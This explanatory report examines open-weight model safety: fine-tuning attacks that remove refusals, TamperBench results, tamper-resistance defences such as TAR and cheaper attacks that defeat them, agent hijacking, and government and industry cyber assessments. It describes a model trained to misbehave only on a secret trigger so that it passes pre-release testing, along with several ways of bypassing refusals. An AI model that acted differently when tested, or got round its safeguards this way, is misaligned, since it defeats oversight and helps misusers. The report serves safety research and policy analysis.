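A company that offers fine-tuning can screen the training data. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 harmful examples, but GPT-4 judged all 100 to be harmful, so better screening would catch crude attempts. However, the researchers also wrote ten examples with no harmful content. These passed every screen they tried, and training on them raised the rate of very harmful answers to 87.3%.

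The provider can also mix its own safety examples into the customer's data. Adding 100 of them to the 100 harmful examples cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, still about 13 times the rate before fine-tuning. For the harmless Alpaca data, adding safety examples cut the rate from 31.8% to 19.7% at best.

Finally, it can test the altered model before letting the customer use it. The team showed how an attacker could get a model past such a test by training it to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. That model gave very harmful answers to 4.2% of test requests without the phrase and 63.3% of those with it.

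A provider that keeps a model's weights private can still filter answers, watch for abuse and withdraw the model after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company reverted GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It couldn't do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

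### TamperBench

Each of these teams chose its own models, training data and scoring, so their results are hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied one procedure to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The 21 included pretrained models, chat models, and five copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist attacks.

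The team tried nine kinds of tampering. Two retrain the model on harmless text, to imitate accidental damage, and six retrain it on harmful examples. An automated search made 40 attempts with different settings for each combination of model and retraining method, or 6,720 attempts in all. The ninth kind leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt. Searching its settings in the same way would have taken too much computation, so the team used one published configuration.

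For each pairing, they kept the attempt with the highest StrongREJECT score, provided that the model had lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A model that began at 45% had to score at least 40.5%. Attackers want a capable model, and without this limit the selected version of Qwen3-8B would have been one that had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro and was probably too damaged to give much practical help.

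Even with the cap, every model's worst-case score was above 0.74. A model that complied with every request and got 4 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness would score 0.75. The worst-case scores for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special hardening ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

Retraining on harmful requests combined with a jailbreak was usually the most damaging method, producing the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 for the two simpler kinds of harmful retraining, so an attacker would gain little from the added complexity. Harmless retraining also raised scores, but by less.

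The figures are upper estimates of what a single attempt would achieve, because they come from the best of 40 attempts, which partly reflects luck. Reporting the best attempt is a reasonable way to model a determined attacker, who can also try again. The judge didn't check whether the instructions would work.

#### Differences between the families

Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 for harmfulness before tampering and at most 0.90 afterwards. Most of its harmfulness was therefore there from the start, as one would expect from Mistral AI's stated policy. The pretrained version's lower score of 0.31 doesn't show that it was safer, because when the team read ten of its answers, four were incoherent and only one was a refusal.

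The Llama and Qwen families showed opposite patterns. The table gives scores from a second automated judge, averaged over the harmful kinds of tampering. This judge generally gave lower scores than the main one.

| Model | Pretrained version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
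| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

After tampering, the chat and pretrained versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model both refused about 10% of requests, but the chat version's answers were slightly more specific and convincing. This suggests that the chat version was more capable of harm, not necessarily easier to corrupt. Meta's instruction tuning had taught it to answer well, and tampering removed most of its refusals without removing that skill. The tampered chat version of Qwen3-4B refused 15% of requests, against 9% for its pretrained counterpart, and gave weaker answers. Alibaba's training may have made refusals slightly more durable, but the worst-case scores were close (0.85 and 0.89), and Hossain and colleagues don't know what that training involved.

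Small models can look resistant for a similar reason. The smallest pretrained Qwen scored 0.76 on the main judge, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter one, because it wrote worse answers. The two models refused at nearly the same rate.

Two larger models, each tested with 30 attempts per attack, showed no sign of being safer than smaller ones. After plain harmful retraining, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter versions. These checks extend the main result to larger models, but they covered only one or two kinds of tampering, and the largest open-weight models of 2026 are many times bigger, so they don't settle whether the result holds for those models.

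TamperBench included no closed models. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers, said in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. The GPT-3.5 experiments support this, at least for closed models that customers can fine-tune. Rambhatla also considers open models essential to research and accountability.

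### Training a model to resist tampering

Ordinary safety training doesn't prepare a model for someone changing its weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to add that preparation with a method they call TAR. The developer first gives the model a normal safeguard. Then, over and over, the developer simulates a short retraining attack, measures how badly the safeguard has suffered, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack does less damage. The training minimises:

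$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\Big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights the developer will publish, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the same weights after a simulated attack. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attack has defeated the safeguard, and the first term averages it over many attacks. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the published model has lost ordinary ability. The two $\lambda$ values weight these terms, so the method includes a trade-off between resistance and usefulness.

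The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ was crucial. With one version, the model learned to impede the attacker only for the first few steps (updates of the weights), after which the attack quickly recovered. With a different version, the model impeded the simulated attacker throughout its run.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against up to 26 retraining attacks, including some they added because these had broken earlier versions, and report that it resists hundreds of retraining steps. They mainly wanted to keep a model from recovering expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They also applied TAR to refusals, but Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the benefit originally reported for refusals as only marginal.

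#### Thousands of steps or a few hundred

An earlier version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues tested that claim using the developers' code and published model. They found that runs of 1,000 steps could break the defence when repeated with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues found the same weakness in a second method. Its developers had reported that Llama-2-7B-Chat, when defended this way, still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after retraining on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues reproduced this result. But when they shuffled the data and ran each attack five times, the most harmful run was about as bad as with the undefended model in two of the three set-ups. Changes to the training software, or to the wording around the test questions,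 could also make the defences look much weaker.

These changes to the original tests were small, and the team used only the kinds of attack that the developers had said their defences would withstand. The team doesn't conclude that the methods are worthless, since a defence can still make attacks harder. They want developers to make narrower claims, and give the example of safe certification, where one rating means that a safe will resist an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

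The gap between developers' and outside testers' results seems to be general. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers put the best defences at several hundred.

Thousands of training steps can also cost little money. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps in one study of filtered training data cost about $200, or two cents a step. At that price, 500 steps would cost $10. Each step costs more on a larger model, but the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes with model size. Tampering with large models could become expensive if they also need more steps, but might not if they need fewer.

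#### What the defences cost

The published TAR model did better than most of the 21 models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Its worst-case score was 0.12 below the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score of 0.88. After harmful tampering, it refused 38% of requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model.

But the defended model had lost much of its ability before any attack. It scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and a more lenient grader raised the score to 0.24. A developer would be reluctant to publish a model that had lost nearly half its score on a general test in exchange for this much protection.

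The team then rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models with 8 billion parameters. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. On the two chat-trained models, four defences left the average harmfulness score after harmful tampering within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, yet average harmfulness stayed at 0.70 or more. For one of these two, ordinary fine-tuning on the same data caused a similar drop in MMLU-Pro scores, so the defensive technique itself may not have been responsible. The team mostly used default settings, and each defence's developers might have got better results with it.

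Some defences had been designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues also tried a shorter attack in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. They tuned two defences against it. After tuning, Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the pretrained Llama-3-8B. The other, a variant of TAR, cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tuned defences also usually did less damage to the models' abilities. Against the full-strength attack, all the scores remained at 0.82 or higher.

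The weakened attack looks like one by a customer of a fine-tuning service who hides a few harmful examples in an ordinary dataset. It is a poor model of an attack by someone with downloaded weights, who can use as much harmful data as they like. These defences may therefore be more useful to providers of closed models than to publishers of open ones.

### Cheaper attacks on hardened models

Most of these defences assume that the attacker will retrain the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two simpler methods that involve no training. One edits the weights to suppress the internal pattern behind refusals, and the other makes the answer start cooperatively. The paper tries them on TAR and on a "self-destructive" defence, which trains a model so that harmful retraining will ruin its general ability. The table gives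 attack success rates for weight editing of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of the paper's three benchmarks.

| Version of the model | No attack | One edit, chosen in advance | Any of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety training only | 13% | Not reported | 85% |
| With self-destructive training | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| With TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |

The self-destructive defence failed badly, presumably because only retraining triggers the damage, and this attack doesn't retrain the model. TAR resisted the attack much better. In the last column, a request counts as successful if any of 96 edited copies answered it. With a single edit chosen in advance, TAR's rate hardly changed. TAR was weaker on another benchmark, where one such edit raised the success rate from 4% to 30%.

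Kuo and colleagues also developed a partial remedy. Adding the direct edit to the attacks that the model faces in training lowered the success rates of these less resource-intensive methods by 10% to 20%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly argues that resistance to retraining is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity with far fewer resources.

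Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at best make that fine-tuning burdensome.

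## Safety assessments of newly released models

Assessors of newly released models try to measure both how easily people can remove a model's refusals and how much harm the altered model could do. Retraining experiments reveal much less about the harm. Assessors test one model, usually within weeks of its release, to find out how much it could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, how it compares with the best models available, and whether its safeguards would prevent it from helping. Academic benchmarks such as HarmBench mostly compare how often different models comply with harmful requests.

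Some assessors of newly released models work for governments, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Others work for non-profits, the model's developer or a rival company. Assessors can sometimes test systems that academics can't, such as a closed model with its filters switched off. But they work quickly, keep some of their tests private and may have a stake in the result.

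### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its refusals and the same model without them. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap between Safety Trained and Helpful Only LLMs*, measured it for FAR.AI, a research non-profit. They define a model's effective dangerous capability $E$ as its accuracy $a$ multiplied by its compliance rate $c$:

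$$E = a \times c, \qquad \text{safety gap} = E_{\text{without refusals}} - E_{\text{with refusals}}$$

One study tested five Llama 3 chat models, with 1, 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. One of its two methods for removing refusals was to fine-tune a model on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. It measured accuracy as the share of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that a model answered correctly. To measure compliance, it used the questions from the same test that a safety classifier had flagged as dangerous, rewritten as open-ended requests.

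The original models tended to refuse the dangerous requests, and the altered ones mostly complied. Larger models also answered more of the biology questions correctly, so the safety gap widened with size. As a hypothetical example, the gap would be wider for a large model that got 80% of the questions right than for a small one that got 40%, even if both complied with 10% of requests before the change and 90% after it.

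| Model | Capability with refusals | Capability without refusals | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Large | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

The two models refuse equally often, and their refusals are equally easy to remove, but removing them exposes twice as much dangerous ability in the large model because that model has twice as much knowledge. If safety training stays this fragile, each more capable release will leave more dangerous ability exposed.

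A wide gap doesn't mean that a model's safety training was poor. If the large model in this example had refused every request as released, its gap would have been 0.72. A model like Mixtral-Instruct, which had few refusals to remove, would have a small gap however capable it was. The capability without refusals is the more useful number for deciding whether to publish weights, and the gap measures how much the model's behaviour as released understates that capability.

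The measure is rough because picking the right answer from a list is much easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues say their small datasets may not fully reveal what a model can do, and they tried only two ways of removing refusals.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers can run this kind of test before they release a model. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company tested gpt-oss before publishing its weights. OpenAI assumed that someone would retrain the model for harm, and tried to make the most dangerous version it could.

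For biology, the team collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success as it practises a task. The model could browse the web as it worked. For cybersecurity, the team trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises with a hidden target to find.

Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the "High" level of its safety policy in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological ability available to the public, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

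The study supports an argument that releasing a model can be acceptable even though anyone can remove its refusals. The developer assumes that the refusals are gone. If the model at its worst is still below a dangerous level of ability, and little better than what people can already download, publishing it adds little marginal risk, meaning harm beyond what search engines, other models and existing tools already allow. On this argument, refusals are still useful for ordinary users and casual misusers, but the case for release doesn't depend on their stopping anyone more determined.

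The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a good estimate of the worst case. An attacker may later find a better training method, and the developer can't take the weights back. OpenAI also set the danger threshold, ran the tests and made the decision itself. Comparing each model with those already public could also justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last.

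### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Most of the leading open-weight models since 2025 have come from Chinese companies, and CAISI has assessed several of them. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the US models did better on most of the 19 measures, and the DeepSeek models had security weaknesses that could put the people who deploy them at risk. That November, CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model so far but behind the leading US ones.

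The results were more mixed for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judges that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. The table gives the results for its safeguards and for agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions make an agent work for an attacker.

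| Test | What GLM-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose | Refused most, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak |
| 10 tasks in which an agent develops working exploits | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, but many more than US models |
| Hijacking through emails, calendar events and documents | Resisted all the public attacks; held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks tailored to it, but not as long as closed US models |

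The first two rows suggest that GLM-5.2 reacts more to malicious wording than to the nature of the work. Writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is a normal part of defensive security research, so a request for one does not have to sound malicious. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B showed a similar weakness in the DecodingTrust tests, where it complied with requests for harmful actions that looked like routine work. A misuser may therefore be able to get help with such a task by describing it neutrally, without a jailbreak. The public jailbreaks that CAISI tried were of little use, since they often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

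SaferAI, a safety non-profit, judged the same model more harshly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology (biology with both beneficial and harmful applications). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests, which seems to conflict with SaferAI's result. The most likely explanation is that SaferAI's tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, did not state a criminal purpose.

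The unfinished benchmark also shows that when a model refuses most of a test, assessors learn that its safeguards work on that test but not how capable it is. To compare abilities, assessors need a version of the closed model with fewer safeguards, which only its developer can provide.

### Weak training or missing filters

As with the 2026 benchmarks, filters may explain part of the closed models' lead in these comparisons, so the lead alone doesn't show that Z.ai is worse than US companies at training models to refuse. CAISI helps to separate the effects of filters (system-level safeguards) and safety training (model-level safeguards) by recording which of them were active in each test.

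When CAISI tested safeguards, the US models had both safety training and filters, as they do for the public. GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models had only their training, because CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. Comparing the US and Chinese models fairly shows the safeguards each kind of user faces, but comparing the Chinese models with each other is better evidence about training, since none of them had filters. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, probably because of a difference in training.

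CAISI's ability tests provide some further evidence. In these tests, the closed models had their filters switched off but kept their safety training. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code.

| Model | Access | ExploitBench score with safety training but no filters |
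|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 40.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21.4% |

A model that consistently refused to write exploits would have scored close to zero. The closed models' safety training didn't stop them from writing exploits, so filters probably account for much of the protection in their public versions. For exploit development at least, GLM-5.2's main disadvantage seems to be the lack of filters rather than unusually weak training. CAISI ran no such comparison for biology, so the US models' stricter record there could come from either training or filters.

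UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found that open-weight models' safety training was a minor obstacle, and describes its tests as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program works), but complied after a few more attempts.

### How far behind open-weight models are

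If refusals provide so little protection, the danger of a release depends mostly on the model's ability. UK AISI compared open-weight models with older closed ones to estimate how many months behind the open-weight models were. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. In UK AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

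The estimate combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model almost seven months older. UK AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it made no special effort to maximise their performance.

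The open-weight models were also cheaper. One long run of the network attack cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one Claude run would cover about 70 DeepSeek runs, although DeepSeek did not get as far in each.

A joint UK and US test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, was more reassuring. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places the model well below the frontier. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. With their filters off, the strongest closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

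The network attack had 32 steps, and UK AISI and CAISI estimate that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest US models. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-protected company would be a harder target.

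Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting any of this. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site, cites the joint test as a sign that the alarm over open-weight models "may exceed the threat". That was a reasonable reading of Kimi K3's results, which fit well with OpenAI's argument that weak refusals matter less when a model can't complete the most serious attacks. But the article was about GLM-5.3, a considerably more capable model.

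### GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published an assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic followed on 29 September with Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues' *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026).

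CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but put it about four months behind the best US models. Anthropic found it almost level with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had released only to selected security organisations because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares the two assessments. CAISI, Anthropic and Z.ai give three quite different ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3.

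| Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model | How the tester counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Partial credit, combined over three rounds |
| CAISI | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% | Partial credit, best of three attempts |
| Anthropic | 12.2% (50 of 410 attempts) | Mythos Preview: 13.7% (56 of 410) | Complete exploits only, every attempt |

Anthropic's count is the strictest, which explains why both of its percentages are so low. A difference of six successes in 410 attempts could easily be chance, so the two models are effectively tied on this test. The choice of comparison model explains most of the remaining disagreement. Mythos Preview dates from April 2026, four months before GLM-5.3, while Z.ai compared its model with the newer Mythos 5. All three results are consistent with GLM-5.3 having caught up with the best closed model of spring 2026 but not with those of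 late summer.

Anthropic also set 100 tasks that required a model to take full control of an open-source program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. Although the success rates are low, the increase from zero matters because an attacker may need only one working exploit.

In a less formal trial, an Anthropic researcher ran GLM-5.3 against a local copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. This cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Both trials had an expert in charge, so they are weak evidence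 of what a beginner could achieve.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests that the security company Irregular ran on the released weights. GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three at least once, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In a separate test, models looked for flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. GLM-5.3 had help from code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs examined, and Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models. Tests that use public software can therefore overstate a model's skill at finding flaws in unfamiliar programs.

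### GLM-5.3's refusals

GLM-5.3 refuses direct requests to attack a critical system. Fasano and colleagues tried three ways around its refusals in a simulated setting, with 50 trials of each. They report that none of these attacks succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on, but two were not possible against Claude.

| Method | What it requires | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
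| A false explanation of the task | A prompt | 64% | Refused |
| Control over how the model's reasoning begins | Control of the software running the model | 92% | Anthropic's service doesn't allow it |
| Removing refusals by editing the model | The weights | 100% | Outsiders don't have the weights |

Only the first method allows a direct comparison of how the models respond. With 50 trials, GLM-5.3's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 76%, still far from Claude's. Part of that difference may come from Anthropic's filters, since the Claude models had all their safeguards in place. The other two results show what publishing the weights makes possible. They don't show that GLM-5.3's training was worse than Claude's, because Claude's refusals might be just as easy to remove if its weights were public.

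Editing the weights of GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 hours of GPU time and cost $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The edited model refused only 2% to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and did no worse on science questions. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and TamperBench had mostly tested models with up to 8 billion, so this is evidence that much larger models are vulnerable too. Lermen and colleagues had spent less than $200 on Llama-2-70B-chat, but a small group could still afford the higher cost of editing GLM-5.3. Most people wouldn't have to pay it, because altered copies appeared online within days of the model's release.

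Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and the results favour Anthropic's way of releasing models. Vonk points out that Anthropic also ends its post by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. The findings on ability are still credible, because CAISI and Irregular also rated GLM-5.3 above every earlier open-weight model, and Z.ai had issued its own warning. The bypass rates have less independent support, although years of academic experiments have also found that refusals are easy to remove.

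Fasano and colleagues say Z.ai released the model "without meaningful safeguards", but the company says it added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). It also stresses the benefits for defenders. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes a public ledger in which Z.ai listed 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects, and a programme that limited the most sensitive features to vetted security partners.

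Both descriptions can be accurate, because screening, monitoring and vetting protect only Z.ai's own service. Downloaded copies are protected only by the model's trained refusals, which Anthropic was able to remove.

### Testing the case for release on stronger models

Kimi K3 came closer than GLM-5.3 to meeting the two conditions in OpenAI's argument, that a model is safe even in the worst case and that it adds little marginal risk. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage of ExploitBench, and it was only moderately ahead of GLM-5.2. But UK AISI and CAISI didn't retrain it to be harmful, so their test can't show how dangerous it could become if someone did.

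The release of GLM-5.3 is much harder to defend on these grounds. In Z.ai's own tests it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, so it added a lot to what was already public. In Anthropic's tests it also came close to a model that its developer had considered too dangerous for general release. OpenAI's argument has always depended on how capable a model is, so a developer can't use it to justify releasing one this good at hacking, and would instead have to show that the benefits to defenders outweigh the risk. These tests don't show whether criminals have used GLM-5.3 in real attacks.

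Tests of a model as released can also miss abilities that further training would add. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 only through further fine-tuning, with no new pretraining or change of design. GLM-5.2's weights had then been public for about two months. Anyone with enough data, computing power and skill could in principle have given GLM-5.2 similar training, and an assessment of it as released would have missed more than half of the ability that this training produced. Few attackers have the resources of an AI company, but OpenAI's approach of training a model for harm before measuring it is the better way to estimate the worst case. CAISI tested no model whose refusals had been removed, and describes its safeguard results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

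Biology remains the larger uncertainty. UK AISI warns that its findings on cyber ability don't carry over to other fields, and OpenAI's study covered a model from 2025. CAISI's biology questions for GLM-5.2 tested whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. The results show that the model is more willing than its US rivals to discuss sensitive subjects, but not how much it would help someone trying to make a weapon.

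## Human studies and recorded misuse

An altered copy of GLM-5.3 that complies with almost any request can cause harm only if someone uses it. Two kinds of evidence help show whether the loss of refusals has led to harm. Researchers have given people weapons-related tasks and measured how much a model helped them, and investigators have recorded attacks in which criminals and governments used models. Both kinds of evidence must be compared with what the same people could have done without the model.

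### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a way to make this comparison. They define the marginal risk of open models as the extra risk that society faces because of them, relative to closed models, older technology such as web search, or some other stated baseline. Their framework adapts a method from computer security and has six steps:

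1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Phishing is an example of why the third step matters. An open-weight model can write fraudulent emails, but spam filters check emails whether a person or a model wrote them, so some of the extra emails will never reach anyone.

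Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse, on subjects from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, but not that the six were wrong.

They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be low for the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open ones. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images altered without the subject's consent. People could tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop, and victims had already come forward.

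*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by a European watchdog in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Image models are outside the debate about refusals in chat models, but they are a useful contrast. Unlike advice about malware or pathogens, the image is itself the harm, so the user needs no further skill, and there is an identifiable victim who may report it.

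The low rating for software flaws is now out of date. It relied on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models wouldn't greatly change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3, released two and a half years later, can build exploits, which puts both assumptions in doubt.

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in 2024. The report found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence, and prepare to act if the risks grew.

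Marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues define it, concerns the release of a model, whereas the value of safety training depends on a narrower comparison. Let $H_0$ be the harm a person could do with a search engine and existing tools, $H_r$ the harm with a model that still refuses, and $H_u$ the harm with the same model after someone has removed its refusals. Then:

$$\text{harm added by the unrestricted model} = H_u - H_0, \qquad \text{harm prevented by refusals} = H_u - H_r$$

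If an unrestricted model is no more useful than a search engine, refusals have little to prevent, however easily people can remove them. A study would need three groups of participants to measure both how much an unrestricted model helps beyond a search engine and how much of that help refusals prevent. The main human studies have used two groups.

### Biology studies with human participants

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal et al., 2023) is the study closest to the question. Participants in a hackathon tried to find out how to obtain and release a pandemic virus by typing openly malicious questions into two versions of Llama-2-70B, one with Meta's safeguards and one that the researchers had retrained to comply. The original usually refused, but the retrained version gave some participants nearly all the key information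 they needed to obtain the virus.

This is good evidence that Llama-2's refusals kept some information from people who asked for it directly, and that retraining made it available again. It is poor evidence of marginal risk because no control group used only a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues point out that information of this kind was already public online, so participants might have found as much without any model. The openly malicious wording of the questions probably also made the original model look more protective than it would be against someone who rephrased them. Nobody tested whether the participants could have acted on what they learned.

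Later studies added a control group, but they generally compared people using models with people using only the internet, and didn't compare the same model with and without its refusals.

| Study | Task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
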